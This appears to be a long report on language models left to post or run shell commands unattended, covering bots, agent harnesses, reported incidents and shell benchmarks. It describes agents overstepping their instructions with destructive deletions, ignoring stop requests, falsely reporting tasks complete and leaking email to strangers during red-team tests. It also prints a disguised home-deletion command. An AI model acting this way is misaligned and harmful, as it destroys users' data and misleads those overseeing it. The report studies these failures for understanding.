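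Arthur Holland Michel, who writes for the International Committee of the Red Cross, worried mainly about scale. He asked what a hundred people could do together if one person could post 30,000 comments in a few days. Kilcher answered that the model was hard to aim at anything in particular and usually went wrong in odd ways. Both points are plausible. GPT-4chan could produce hostile text in bulk, but a campaign against a particular person needs text that stays about that person.

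Kilcher also defended the model on scientific grounds. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. Kurenkov objected that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a model could improve just by forgetting what it had learned and answering more randomly. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, thought that such a good score for such a toxic model was a real contribution because it exposed a weak test, but Kilcher could have shown this weakness without posting on 4chan.

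Vee also pointed out that Kilcher worked outside any institution, so no ethics board had authority over him. On 21 June Percy Liang, an AI researcher at Stanford, published a statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. By then the bots had been off for at least a month.

### What removing the weights achieved

Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before he released the model. The company was working on "gating", which makes people request access or agree to conditions before they can download a model, but it wasn't ready. After the complaints, chief executive Clément Delangue called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" in the discussion KCramer had started. Even so, Hugging Face had decided after much internal debate to keep the model available, provided that its documentation carried clear warnings and the box for trying it on the web page was switched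 off.

Other users argued that it made no sense to leave the weights up while Hugging Face finished the gate. Hugging Face rushed the gate out, applied it to GPT-4chan on 7 June, and soon afterwards blocked downloads altogether. By then the model had been downloaded more than 1,000 times according to most reports, or more than 1,400 according to The Gradient. These counts may include repeat downloads by the same person, and they don't show what anyone did with the files.

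The block worked on Hugging Face itself, where one user who wanted the model for research found that the usual line of code for loading it now returned an error. But another user, Aspie96, had already copied the weights to the Internet Archive and the smaller files to GitHub, and posted the links in the same discussion. Aspie96 also wrote under Kilcher's Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*, that people could get the model by torrent, downloading it from other users' computers. The 4chan dataset and GPT-J were still public, so a person with some skill could have recreated the model.

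Removal therefore made GPT-4chan less convenient to get and ended Hugging Face's part in distributing it. Anyone who searched for a few minutes could still find a copy, because the weights had already been public. The removal also had no effect on the bots, which Kilcher had retired before he published the weights. According to Kilcher, 4chan blocked him at some point. 4chan's control over its own site was more useful for stopping the posts than Hugging Face's control over the model.

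Kilcher said in his defence that he had not made it easier to run a hate-speech bot, because he had kept the posting program to himself and most websites require a login. Kurenkov disagreed, because the trained model and the code to run it had spared others the first several steps. Kilcher conceded that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant. A competent programmer would probably have found it easier to write the posting program than to train the model, which supports Kurenkov's argument.

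### nostalgebraist-autoresponder

The Tumblr bot nostalgebraist-autoresponder, which users called Frank, posted for far longer and caused much less trouble. The blogger nostalgebraist built it to imitate their own blog, at first to amuse friends.

The project's dates have to be inferred mostly from the models it used. The earliest versions used the second-largest GPT-2 and then the largest "once it was released", so the project began before November 2019. In May 2021, nostalgebraist (2021) uploaded the weights of a version based on GPT-Neo, *nostalgebraist-autoresponder-2_7b*, less than two months after EleutherAI released GPT-Neo. In its final months the bot ran on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, which Meta introduced in February 2023. The project therefore lasted more than three years and continued after ChatGPT's release.

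For each post, the software generated about ten candidates and used several small classifiers, programs that score text, to choose among them. The most important classifier predicted whether a post would get more likes and reblogs than other posts from around the same time. To save memory on the graphics card, the classifiers reused the output of the language model's middle layers, which nostalgebraist found worked best for judging something as abstract as popularity.

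Selection can make a bot look considerably better than its model. Suppose one in ten of the model's drafts is funny. If the drafts are independent and the classifier always recognises the funny ones, a bot that picks from batches of ten will post something funny about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). These numbers are invented, and no real classifier is that good.

It is unclear whether the bot always ran unattended. In a later account, nostalgebraist describes this automatic selection but does not mention whether a person also read posts before they went out. The author did step in between versions to replace the model, collect more training text and adjust the training. By the end, maintaining the bot had become exhausting.

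The reported failures were mild. Frank's early posts copied the surface of nostalgebraist's style but were very incoherent, with familiar names and ideas in nonsensical places. As Frank became popular, nostalgebraist increasingly trained it on other people's Tumblr posts, which made it sound less like nostalgebraist. A final round of training on the original blog partly reversed this. Frank also contradicted itself about its traits from one post to the next. nostalgebraist often found Frank very funny, though the collected examples are cherry-picked.

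The classifier did not distinguish good attention from bad, so a post that annoyed thousands of people could in principle have scored as high as a good joke. nostalgebraist reports that the classifier did not make the bot flatter its readers and, if anything, did the opposite.

### Posting compared with running commands

| | GPT-4chan | nostalgebraist-autoresponder | Command loop |
|---|---|---|---|
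| Model | Fine-tuned GPT-J | Fine-tuned GPT-2, GPT-Neo and later Llama, among others | Any |
| Where the model ran | Unclear, but not behind OpenAI's API | On a graphics card; whose is unclear | Any computer or API |
| Did a person approve each action? | No | Unclear | Depends on the harness |
| Who chose the goal | Kilcher | nostalgebraist | Whoever writes the task |
| What the model's text could change | Threads on one board | One blog and its replies | Anything the user's account can change |
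| Feedback | Other posts in the thread | Likes and reblogs, through the classifier | The output of each command |
| Who could stop it | Kilcher or 4chan | nostalgebraist or Tumblr | Whoever controls the computer |

Both bots show that a hobbyist in this period could keep an open model posting in public, and that an unattended model can affect strangers who don't know it is there. GPT-4chan didn't need to be especially capable to do this, because 4chan let it post quickly and its owner, Kilcher, wasn't reading what it wrote.

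Neither bot shows that its model could plan. Their creators decided that the bots would post, where, and roughly how often. Ordinary code did the posting, and the model only wrote the text. Fooling people on a forum is not strong evidence of ability either. A commenter under Kilcher's Reddit post remembered a chat bot that picked an unusual word from a message and replied with an old message containing the same word. It used no machine learning, yet dozens of people reportedly took it for a person.

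Almost any text is a valid post, whereas a shell command with one wrong character may fail or do something else. Posts also depend much less on one another than commands do. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, about 18 out of 20 separate posts will be fine, and readers will ignore the other two. But if a task needs 20 commands in a row and the model cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish the task only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). GPT-4chan's 30,000 posts were short tasks, most of which could go wrong without affecting the next, so they give little indication of how GPT-J would have done on a single long task.

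## Reports of command loops left to run

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, people began publishing accounts of models working through longer tasks on a computer, one command after another. Nearly all the early accounts involved OpenAI's models. Open-weight models appeared in later accounts, once people could run more capable ones at home. Many recent reports don't name the model.

### ChatGPT with a real terminal

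In *Alice*, greshake gave ChatGPT a real terminal, whereas Degrave had it imitate one. The model ran on OpenAI's servers, and its commands ran on the user's computer. OpenAI did not yet offer ChatGPT through an API, so greshake used an unofficial route and chose not to publish that part of the code. *Alice* therefore dates from before March 2023, when the API opened.

The user typed a request in ordinary words, and ChatGPT replied with one or more commands. The harness ran them in order and returned the output, along with status codes showing whether each command had succeeded. ChatGPT then either wrote new commands to fix an error or summed up the result for the user. greshake wrote that the user "should be able to" accept, skip or deny commands, and asked users to check everything that ran. However, one of the sample requests was to build a small web application "unattended" and report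 at the end.

greshake listed four failures. ChatGPT made up terminal output. It mixed explanations into its commands, which a shell would try to run. It rarely came up with a second plan when the first one failed. And it kept insisting that it had no access to a computer, so the harness had to add text at every step to keep it in its role. Base models have roughly the opposite problem, since they readily continue a terminal session but may ignore a request.

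Alice did badly on tasks with many steps. That was also why greshake doubted that ChatGPT could escape from a sandbox, though the next version might be different.

Mandis's GPT-3 toy also ran scripts without approval, but it wasn't a command loop, because it ran one script per question and then stopped. Mandis had wanted to know what type of monitor he had connected, and the toy did "remarkably well" on questions of that kind, which a single command can often answer. He added a dry-run mode that showed the script without running it, and later a copy that people could run on a remote machine. He was sure the toy would try to delete important system files if asked.

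### aquarium

aquarium went further and let the model choose one command after another without approval. By default it used gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI API model released in March 2023, so it is no older than that. A run goes as follows:

1. The user starts the harness with a goal, such as running a server for the game Minecraft.
2. The harness sends the model the goal and a list of the commands so far with their outcomes, and asks for the next command.
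3. The harness runs that command in a Docker container.
4. The harness asks the model to summarise the output. If the output is too long, the model summarises it in pieces and then summarises the summaries.
5. The harness adds the summary to the list and goes back to step 2, until it reaches a limit, which is 30 commands unless the user changes it.

Summaries save space in the context window, but the model then chooses later commands based on its own account of what happened. If it summarises a failed installation as a success, the mistake stays in the list of summaries.

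The prompt tells the model that it controls an Ubuntu Linux server and must not reply with "any judgement, questions or explanations". This addresses the extra text that spoiled Alice's commands, but it also rules out asking what the user meant.

Given the Minecraft goal, the model began sensibly by updating the list of available software and installing Java. Another run's goal was a port scan of amazon.com, a check of which network services its computers offer. The model tried to run the scanner nmap, which wasn't installed. After the harness returned the error, the model installed nmap and carried on.

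A third run was meant to set up a chat server. The model installed the software and opened port 6667, the usual port for that kind of chat, in the firewall. Nobody had mentioned the firewall, but people need to be able to reach a chat server. The model then ran `sudo -i`, which opens a new shell with administrator rights and waits for input. The run hung because aquarium cannot send input to a program that is already running.

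aquarium's author had met the same problem with software installations, which stop to ask whether to continue, and had made the harness add `-y` to answer yes in advance. That removed a small approval step that had nothing to do with AI.

The container kept all this away from the user's own files, but it had an internet connection, so the port scan still reached Amazon. aquarium also recorded its commands and terminal output in log files, which is more than most of the earlier tools did. Users could connect it to an open-weight model on their own computer, but there is no known record of how such a run went.

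### A shell script that writes shell scripts

aquarium's author cited two inspirations. One was an xkcd comic about keeping computer viruses on a set of virtual machines, like fish in a tank. The other was a thought experiment published in 2022, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*.

It imagines a very capable language model that seems safe because it only predicts text. The model has no wants and no memory between requests, and can't think coherently for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The owner asks for a better way. This time the model returns a short shell script that does three things:

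1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model for code that would carry it out.
3. It runs that code with `eval`, a shell command that executes text.

The owner reads the script and decides not to run it. The rest of the story describes what might have happened if the owner had run it. The script might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. Or one of the generated programs might have detected that the others were badly coordinated and written a better version of the whole script, which might then have spread to other machines and shut down competing programs.

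The argument is that an agent can arise without anyone building one and without the model having hidden motives. A program that repeatedly prompts a model for ideas and runs them is a good answer to the question, so a model trained to give good answers may suggest it, just as it might suggest a shop. In the title, the tiger is the search for good answers, and agents are the means by which it does harm.

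The model's task in the last part of the thought experiment's story is hard. Its programs have to work on an unfamiliar machine, and the author concedes that the model had to make up the name of the command for calling itself. The printed script also misspells a variable, so the shell would send the model an empty suggestion each time. This is presumably a slip, but real loops fail on details this small. For example, aquarium's chat server run ended because a shell was waiting for somebody to type.

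The first part assumes much less, and the later reports support it fairly well. A model can write a harmful script without having a goal of its own. In the story, the owner prevented any harm by choosing to read the script. Mandis's toy and aquarium both omit that step.

### Loops for open models

Such loops soon took very little code. Willison (2023), in *hubcap.php*, admired a 24-line program by Dave Hulbert that asked a model for the next command towards a goal and ran it after three seconds unless the user pressed Ctrl+C. This reverses the usual approval step, so commands run even when the user is away. The program called its model through Willison's own command-line tool, so which model it used depended on how the user had set up that tool.

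*pocket-ASI* was built for open-weight models on the user's own computer. It gives the model a bash shell in a container and runs commands without the user's approval. Its documentation names Llama 3 and CodeQwen 1.5, which both came out in April 2024, so it dates from then or later. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, evidently as a joke.

The model can change its own settings, including the temperature, and can rewrite its main goal, which the harness reads into the prompt from a text file in the container. The model can also edit a second file of instructions, but the rest of its instructions are fixed. If the goal file is missing, for example because the model deleted it by accident, the harness goes back to the original, default goal.

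According to the documentation, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 soon began printing nonsense, and a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote blog posts instead of commands. CodeQwen 1.5 did fairly well. The models tended to copy example commands and earlier output, and once output began to reappear as a comment, an endless loop soon followed. They also often tried to delete things at random or change system files. No published run shows a model changing its goal for any recognisable purpose. The developer warned that a container is "NOT proper isolation" and suggested using a computer that one wouldn't mind losing.

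Open Interpreter, a more practical tool, turned requests into code and commands. It could use a local model through Ollama, a program for running open models, and normally asked for confirmation before running anything. One user put it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, hoping to leave it to write software on its own. They reported that this didn't really work because they found no way to feed a command's output back to the model. Open Interpreter was designed to do this, so they may have missed something. They also wanted a model trained only on permissively licensed code, and the suitable version of StarCoder2, with 15 billion parameters, was very slow without a graphics card.

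### A computer that would not start

The best-known early accident happened in 2024 to Buck Shlegeris, who studies AI risk and runs the nonprofit Redwood Research. He asked an agent he had written to log in to his desktop computer from his laptop. The agent's harness, a few hundred lines of Python, used an API to reach Anthropic's Claude on a company's servers. The harness ran commands without human approval.

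Shlegeris didn't know the desktop's network address, so the agent scanned the network for it. According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, which quotes The Register's report, the agent found the desktop and logged in without a password, because Shlegeris had already set up login keys. His account there had administrator rights. He had expected the agent to stop once it found the computer, but it went on to examine the system, install updates that included a new version of the Linux kernel, and edit the settings of the program that starts the machine. After a reboot, the desktop no longer started.

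Shlegeris had walked away and forgotten about the agent. He came back about ten minutes later, according to Neowin's *Rogue AI goes admin mode*, and by his own account was "amused enough to just let it continue", so only the first part of the run was unattended.

The agent went beyond the request, but its instructions encouraged this. A Slashdot reader who had looked at the log pointed out that Shlegeris had told the agent in its prompt that it needn't ask before installing software and should carry on without the user's help wherever it could. When the agent logged in to the desktop, it also received a notice that 227 updates were ready to install. For a model that continues text, installing them was a likely next step. The prompt and the notice explain the behavior well enough, though another reader guessed that the original request had dropped out of the context window, which can happen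 in long runs.

### Personal agents at home

Loops of this kind reached many more people in January 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source harness by Peter Steinberger and a community of volunteers. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes it as a viral sensation under its earlier name, Clawdbot. Users send it requests through WhatsApp, Discord or a similar service. It can run shell commands, keep notes between conversations, and wake itself every 30 minutes to check for things to do.

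According to the *OpenClaw* documentation, the agent has full access to the computer by default when only its owner is using it. A sandbox, which confines commands much as a container does, is optional. The documentation also recommends a current flagship model from a provider the user trusts, so many people who run OpenClaw on a small computer at home are probably using a company's API model. A phrase like "my local agent" may refer only to the harness.

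Some of these reports involve open-weight models. Faria, in *When Chat Turns into Control*, ran OpenClaw with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on a mid-range gaming card, the RTX 3070. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises an October test on a Mac mini with a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 4B. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder, although it refused one request to create a file there. The sandbox was off, so the test shows what the harness allowed when someone tried it, but not that a 4-billion-parameter model would look for those files on its own.

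In another 2026 case, a developer gave a programming task to a coding agent called pi, which was using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, and left the house. While the developer was out, the agent ran `rm -rf`, which deletes folders without asking. AI-Radar's *Autonomous Agents and the Local Deployment Challenge* gives the model's name as "Qwen3.627B", running the version number and size together. AI Productivity's *Local LLM Agent on Raspberry Pi Deletes Files With rm -rf* confuses the agent with the Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and misreads the run-together name as a model of about 627 million parameters, roughly 43 times smaller than the real one. It adds that the command removed only a build cache, a set of files that a computer can generate again, in which case the developer lost some time but no work.

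### Made-up output and false reports

Stopping the model after each command prevents most invented terminal output, but it does not prevent agents from making false statements in their reports to users.

The best evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in February 2026. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had unrestricted shell access and ran commands without a person approving each one.

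One of the researchers gave a made-up password to Ash, a Kimi agent that belonged to somebody else, and later asked Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After some discussion, and two confirmations from the researcher, Ash wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there.

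A status code would not have exposed this, since the reset itself presumably worked; somebody had to look at the mailbox. A person can check a long unattended run this way only by deciding in advance what to look at, and the agent's own report is little help in making that choice.

### Repetition and runs that don't stop

Repetition was one of the main failures of pocket-ASI's small models. It also occurred with the much stronger models in the study by Shapira and colleagues, but for a different reason. An agent told to check its email and reply when appropriate kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it what counted as finished. Its owners tried having it keep track of its replies, and eventually limited it to unread messages.

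Command limits are the usual remedy, along with time limits such as pocket-ASI's ten seconds per command. They are easy to build and do end runs. But a limit of 30 commands doesn't measure progress, so it stops productive runs as well as stuck ones.

A limit on the loop also doesn't stop programs the model has already started. When a researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file and watch whether it went stale, Ash wrote two background scripts that would run forever, said the setup was complete, and moved on. If the harness had stopped asking Ash for commands at that point, both scripts would have kept running. Shutting down the container or virtual machine stops such scripts along with the loop.

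People can also misjudge what they see. In the same study, an owner saw two agents in what looked like an endless exchange, panicked, and took one of them down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. The researchers then set up a similar exchange on purpose, and the agents ended it themselves after about an hour.

Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that after a software engineer gave his agent access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. The article does not establish which model he used.

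### Doing more than the user asked

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of them. Landymore quotes her messages telling it to stop in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. The messages had no effect, and she had to run to her Mac mini to end the program. The published accounts do not name the model.

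Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* gives a likely explanation. The inbox was large enough to fill the context window, so the harness compressed the earlier conversation, which kept the director's main task but lost or blurred her instruction to wait. A crude harness that drops its oldest lines carries a similar risk, but it can lose the task itself.

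OpenClaw also stores notes in files that it sends to the model again on every turn, so an instruction kept there survives compression. Yue's agent added her rule to such a file after the accident. But the model may still not follow a rule in a file. Letting an agent read mail but not delete it prevents deletions whatever the model writes, although the agent then can't tidy an inbox.

Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked well. The inbox was too small to fill the context window, so the test could not reveal the problem.

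Agents also go beyond a request when they can't carry it out as given. Wispy2891, on the forum Lemmy, posted an example from OpenAI's documentation of GPT-5.6, an API model. In a simulation, a user authorised the model to delete three particular virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so without asking the user it picked three others, ended the programs running on them and removed their working files.

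Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, reports a case in which an agent harmed a stranger, who lost a place on a waiting list. It is unclear which model was involved.

### Destructive commands

The most common stories are about deleted files, and the best documented of them involve API models. In December 2025 Willison (2025) quoted the command with which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted most of a user's Mac:

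`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are ordinary project folders. The last one, `~/`, is the user's entire home folder.

GPT-5.6 made a similar mistake in Codex, now OpenAI's coding agent. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained that the model had tried to point the variable for the home folder's location at a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened to users who had given Codex full access and turned off both the sandbox and automatic review. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another mix-up over a variable, involving Claude Opus 4.8.

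In a larger accident in 2026, a developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of its eleven tasks went well. The last involved clearing out a test folder that contained 614 links to other folders. According to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, the agent followed the links and emptied the real folders too. It deleted 55,550 files, when it was supposed to delete only about 7,300. The deletions took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a rate of more than 500 files a second and too fast for anyone watching to have saved much.

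Each command was close to a correct one, and none of these mistakes required an intent to delete the wrong things. Weaker models make cruder errors, which are often easier to notice.

People rely on three remedies here, and each has failed in a recorded case. Approval failed for a user of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, whose local model had created a number of malformed folders and offered to clean them up. TokenFeed's *Local LLM offers to clean up its own mess* recounts that the user missed the `rm -rf` in the proposed command and accepted it. The model is not named. Wispy2891 joked about why people stop reading such requests, imagining an agent that keeps asking permission to run

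`find . -name '*.tmp' -delete; ${HOME:+rm} -rf ~`

The first half of the command deletes temporary files. In the second half, the shell expands `${HOME:+rm}` to `rm`, which deletes the home folder. A user who has approved twenty harmless clean-ups is unlikely to examine the next one.

The same user's virtual machine protected the rest of the computer but not the project, which had to be inside it for the model to work on. That left backups to protect the project. The user had regularly pushed copies of the code elsewhere and lost little of it, although the disruption was still massive. In the Claude Code accident, the version history was on the same disk, and its contents were lost too.

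### Instructions in the text that a model reads

A command loop gives the model a single stream of text that includes the user's task, command output, and the contents of files and web pages. An instruction on a web page therefore reaches the model in the same form as an instruction from the user. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for attempts to exploit this.

Faria argued that small models are easier to steer off course and so need more protection, but did not test this. The remedy was to switch off OpenClaw's web tools, put every session in a sandbox, and limit who could talk to the agent. OpenClaw's own security check then found nothing serious. These measures remove the easiest ways to steer the agent off course, but an agent that can't read the web is much less useful. Faria also pointed out that even trusted people paste text from elsewhere into a chat.

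None of the home accidents described here involved a hidden instruction on a web page. In the nearest recorded cases, a stranger simply asked the agent for something. Landymore reports that an OpenAI employee claimed to have lost $450,000 when his OpenClaw agent gave its cryptocurrency to someone who begged for it online.

Shapira and colleagues tested this more systematically. The two Claude agents ran shell commands and handed over files for people who weren't their owner. Ash gave a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine, to a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry. Another Kimi agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but sent the whole email containing it when asked for the email. A sandbox would not have prevented any of this, since the agents needed to read the mail to do their job. OpenClaw's documentation warns users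 to treat incoming messages as untrusted. It also advises them to keep strangers out of the agents' channels, advice the researchers had deliberately ignored.

### Why accidents are easier to find than dull runs

Georgi Gerganov, a programmer known for software that runs open models on ordinary computers, used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for a month and a half in 2026, most recently with a stripped-down version of pi. This is the same model and agent that deleted a developer's files. Willison (2026) quotes Gerganov as saying that the model did "small mundane tasks" and was a helpful tool. Gerganov mentioned no accident. Another home user wrote that several agents and scheduled tasks using Qwen3.6 were running smoothly. Neither account became a news story, and neither user said how many commands ran without approval.

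An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose people run a million sessions, and one in a thousand ends with lost files. If one in five people who lose files writes about it, but only one in ten thousand of the others writes about their session, there will be about 200 posts about lost files and 100 about uneventful sessions. About two thirds of the posts will describe lost files, even though only 0.1% of the sessions ended that way.

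Authors also encourage people to report failures rather than successes. Mandis asked readers to tell him if they made his toy do something terrible, but did not ask to hear about the monitors it identified. The incidents with Yue's inbox and Shlegeris's desktop are probably so well known because a misbehaving agent makes a better headline when it belongs to a safety researcher.

The study by Shapira and colleagues has a different bias, because its participants were trying to cause failures. The researchers say they did not set out to estimate how often failures happen. They were surprised that the agents rarely used their ability to act on their own and mostly went back to their owners for detailed instructions.

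Quiet failures also go unreported, as they probably did with the early shell tools. Published reports therefore probably overstate how often agents cause spectacular damage and may well undercount their small errors.

The reports that do exist rarely contain everything needed to judge an open-weight model:

| Case | Model | Where the model ran | Did a person approve each command? |
|---|---|---|---|
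| Alice (by March 2023) | ChatGPT | OpenAI's servers | Intended |
| aquarium (March 2023 or later) | gpt-3.5-turbo by default | OpenAI's servers by default | No |
| pocket-ASI (April 2024 or later) | CodeQwen 1.5, Llama 3 8B and others | The user's computer | No |
| Shlegeris's desktop (2024) | Claude | A company's servers | No |
| *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) | Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Unclear | No |
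| Yue's inbox (February 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| pi and the deleted files (2026) | Qwen3.6-27B | Locally, on the developer's hardware | No |
| Clean-up on r/LocalLLaMA (2026) | Unnamed local model | Locally, on the user's hardware | Yes |
| OpenClaw test (October 2026) | Qwen 3.5 4B | A Mac mini | Unclear |

Only pocket-ASI and the pi case clearly combine a named open-weight model, the user's own hardware and no approval step. The pocket-ASI account is a developer's general description of how several models behaved, and the pi case became public through websites that name different models. Neither account includes the number of successful runs, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Measuring one would require choosing the tasks in advance and counting every attempt, as benchmarks do.

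## Measured ability of open models to write and run shell commands

In the simplest shell benchmarks, a model writes one command at a time. Judging each command is hard because most tasks have several right answers and one wrong letter can reverse what a command does.

### Comparing commands as text

The training pairs for BashGPT-Neo came from the NLC2CMD competition of 2020. Agarwal and colleagues, who organised it, compared each command that a team submitted with reference commands and did not run either. They looked at which program the command called and at its flags (options such as `-l`), and ignored file names. An answer that called the wrong program scored −1. For a command that calls one program, and an answer given with full confidence, the score was otherwise

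½ × (1 + (2 × shared − total) / larger)

Here "shared" is the number of flags that appear in both commands, "total" is the number of different flags across both, and "larger" is the number of flags in the command that has more. A perfect match scores 1.

*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two correct answers to a request for the disk usage of the current folder. `du -s .` prints the total as a plain number, such as 2148, and `du -d 0 -h` prints the same total as 2.1M. The commands have three different flags between them and share none, and the longer command has two, so the competition's method would score the second ½ × (1 − 3/2) = −0.25 against the first. When Westenfelder and colleagues tried that method on 300 pairs of equivalent commands, it recognised only 20% of the pairs as equivalent.

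### How GPT-2 did

A team called Hubris fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2 and came second with 0.513. The winners trained five models of their own and scored 0.532. The organisers' baseline, an older neural network, scored 0.138.

These results slightly overstate GPT-2's ability. Teams could submit five commands for each request and the best one counted, and some of the test requests may have been in the training data. One team's program, which used no language model, looked up the most similar requests in the training data, returned their commands, and scored 0.472.

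Without Hubris's engineering, GPT-2 did very badly. Jenson and Liu, in *Translating Natural Language to Bash Commands using Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the competition's pairs and got −0.95, close to the lowest possible score. GPT-2 often failed to stop or drifted into unrelated text, in one case writing a sentence about the first day of the year before a command. Keeping only the last command and trimming it raised the score to −0.60, still below the −0.19 of a GPT-3 baseline. T5, an open model from Google designed to turn one text into another, reached 0.12 after the same clean-up.

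None of these tests included GPT-J, which would probably have done better than GPT-2 because it was several times larger and was trained on far more code.

### Running the commands

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) ran the commands in containers. Its harness checks whether the model's command and the reference command changed the same files, left the same contents in them, and printed the same output. Any command that matches the reference on all three counts passes, whichever program it calls.

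The disk-usage example would still fail, because 2148 and 2.1M are different text. Westenfelder and colleagues therefore used a second model to compare what the outputs mean, and called the revised benchmark InterCode-ALFA. They also found that 113 of the original 224 tasks were duplicates or had faults, such as impossible requests or reference commands that didn't work. InterCode-ALFA has 300 tasks, each with two correct commands. Their best scoring method was correct on 95% of test pairs. To score the models, they used another method that was correct on about 90% and rejected 17% of the equivalent pairs, so some recorded failures were probably correct answers.

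Agarwal and colleagues pointed out that scoring commands by running them can also mark wrong commands as correct. If a folder holds only text files, a command that deletes the text files and one that deletes everything both leave it empty.

Hugging Face's *nl2sh-1.5b-Q4_K_M* and Hugging Face's *nl2sh-3b-Q4_K_M* give these scores for single commands on InterCode-ALFA:

| Model | Type | Share of 300 tasks solved |
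|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | API | 0.73 |
| nl2sh-3b | Open, fine-tuned for the shell | 0.66 |
| nl2sh-1.5b | Open, fine-tuned for the shell | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Open, not fine-tuned further | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Open, not fine-tuned further | 0.54 |

Mukesh Poudel made the two nl2sh models in much the same way that reshinthadith made BashGPT-Neo, but started from newer models and used 125,770 pairs. The smaller one takes up 941 MB and answers in about a second without a graphics card. The GPT-4o figure comes from Westenfelder and colleagues. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the table does not show how far small open models are behind the best API models now.

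The harness affects these numbers too. Small models often surround a correct command with explanations or formatting, as ChatGPT did in *Alice*. When Westenfelder and colleagues changed the prompt and had their harness extract the command from the reply, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

*Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, by Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens of KU Leuven in Belgium, is the broadest test of models that people can run at home. The researchers tested 22 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, and presented the results in February 2026. They tried ten ways of writing the prompt and used the InterCode-ALFA tasks, minus 12 that they could not score reliably. A model had three turns per attempt, saw the output of its commands after each turn, and had to succeed in at least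 two of three attempts.

The study included 198,000 attempts, all run in containers with no person approving commands. It is a far larger record of open models running shell commands unattended than all the hobbyists' reports combined.

| Model | Score with the simplest prompt | Best score with any of the ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.73 | 0.73 |
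| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Qwen3 14B's 0.82 cannot be compared directly with GPT-4o's 0.73, because the models in this study had more turns and a different scorer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.71 here with the simplest prompt but only 0.46 in the basic test by Westenfelder and colleagues, which shows how much such differences matter.

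Choosing a good model helped much more than choosing a good prompt. Telling the model to act as a Linux expert raised the average from 0.60 to 0.62. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.56, and adding five worked examples similar to the task lowered it to 0.37. The harness had cut more than half of those examples short to save space, and the models often tried to finish the broken example instead of doing the task. Even models trained to follow instructions can fall back into continuing text. Jacobs and colleagues left out base models, so the study offers no direct evidence about GPT-J.

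### Five commands in a row

Most useful jobs take several commands. Suppose that a job takes five, that all five have to be right, and that each one succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chances of finishing are

- 0.62⁵ ≈ 0.09 for nl2sh-1.5b
- 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21 for GPT-4o

A model with an 11-point lead in accuracy on single commands is more than twice as likely to finish the job. To finish half of such jobs, a model would need to get about 87% of its commands right.

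A command loop can improve on this by letting the model retry after an error. If every failure produced an error message, and a second try were as likely to work as the first, nl2sh-1.5b would get each step right 86% of the time (1 − 0.38²) and finish all five steps 46% of the time.

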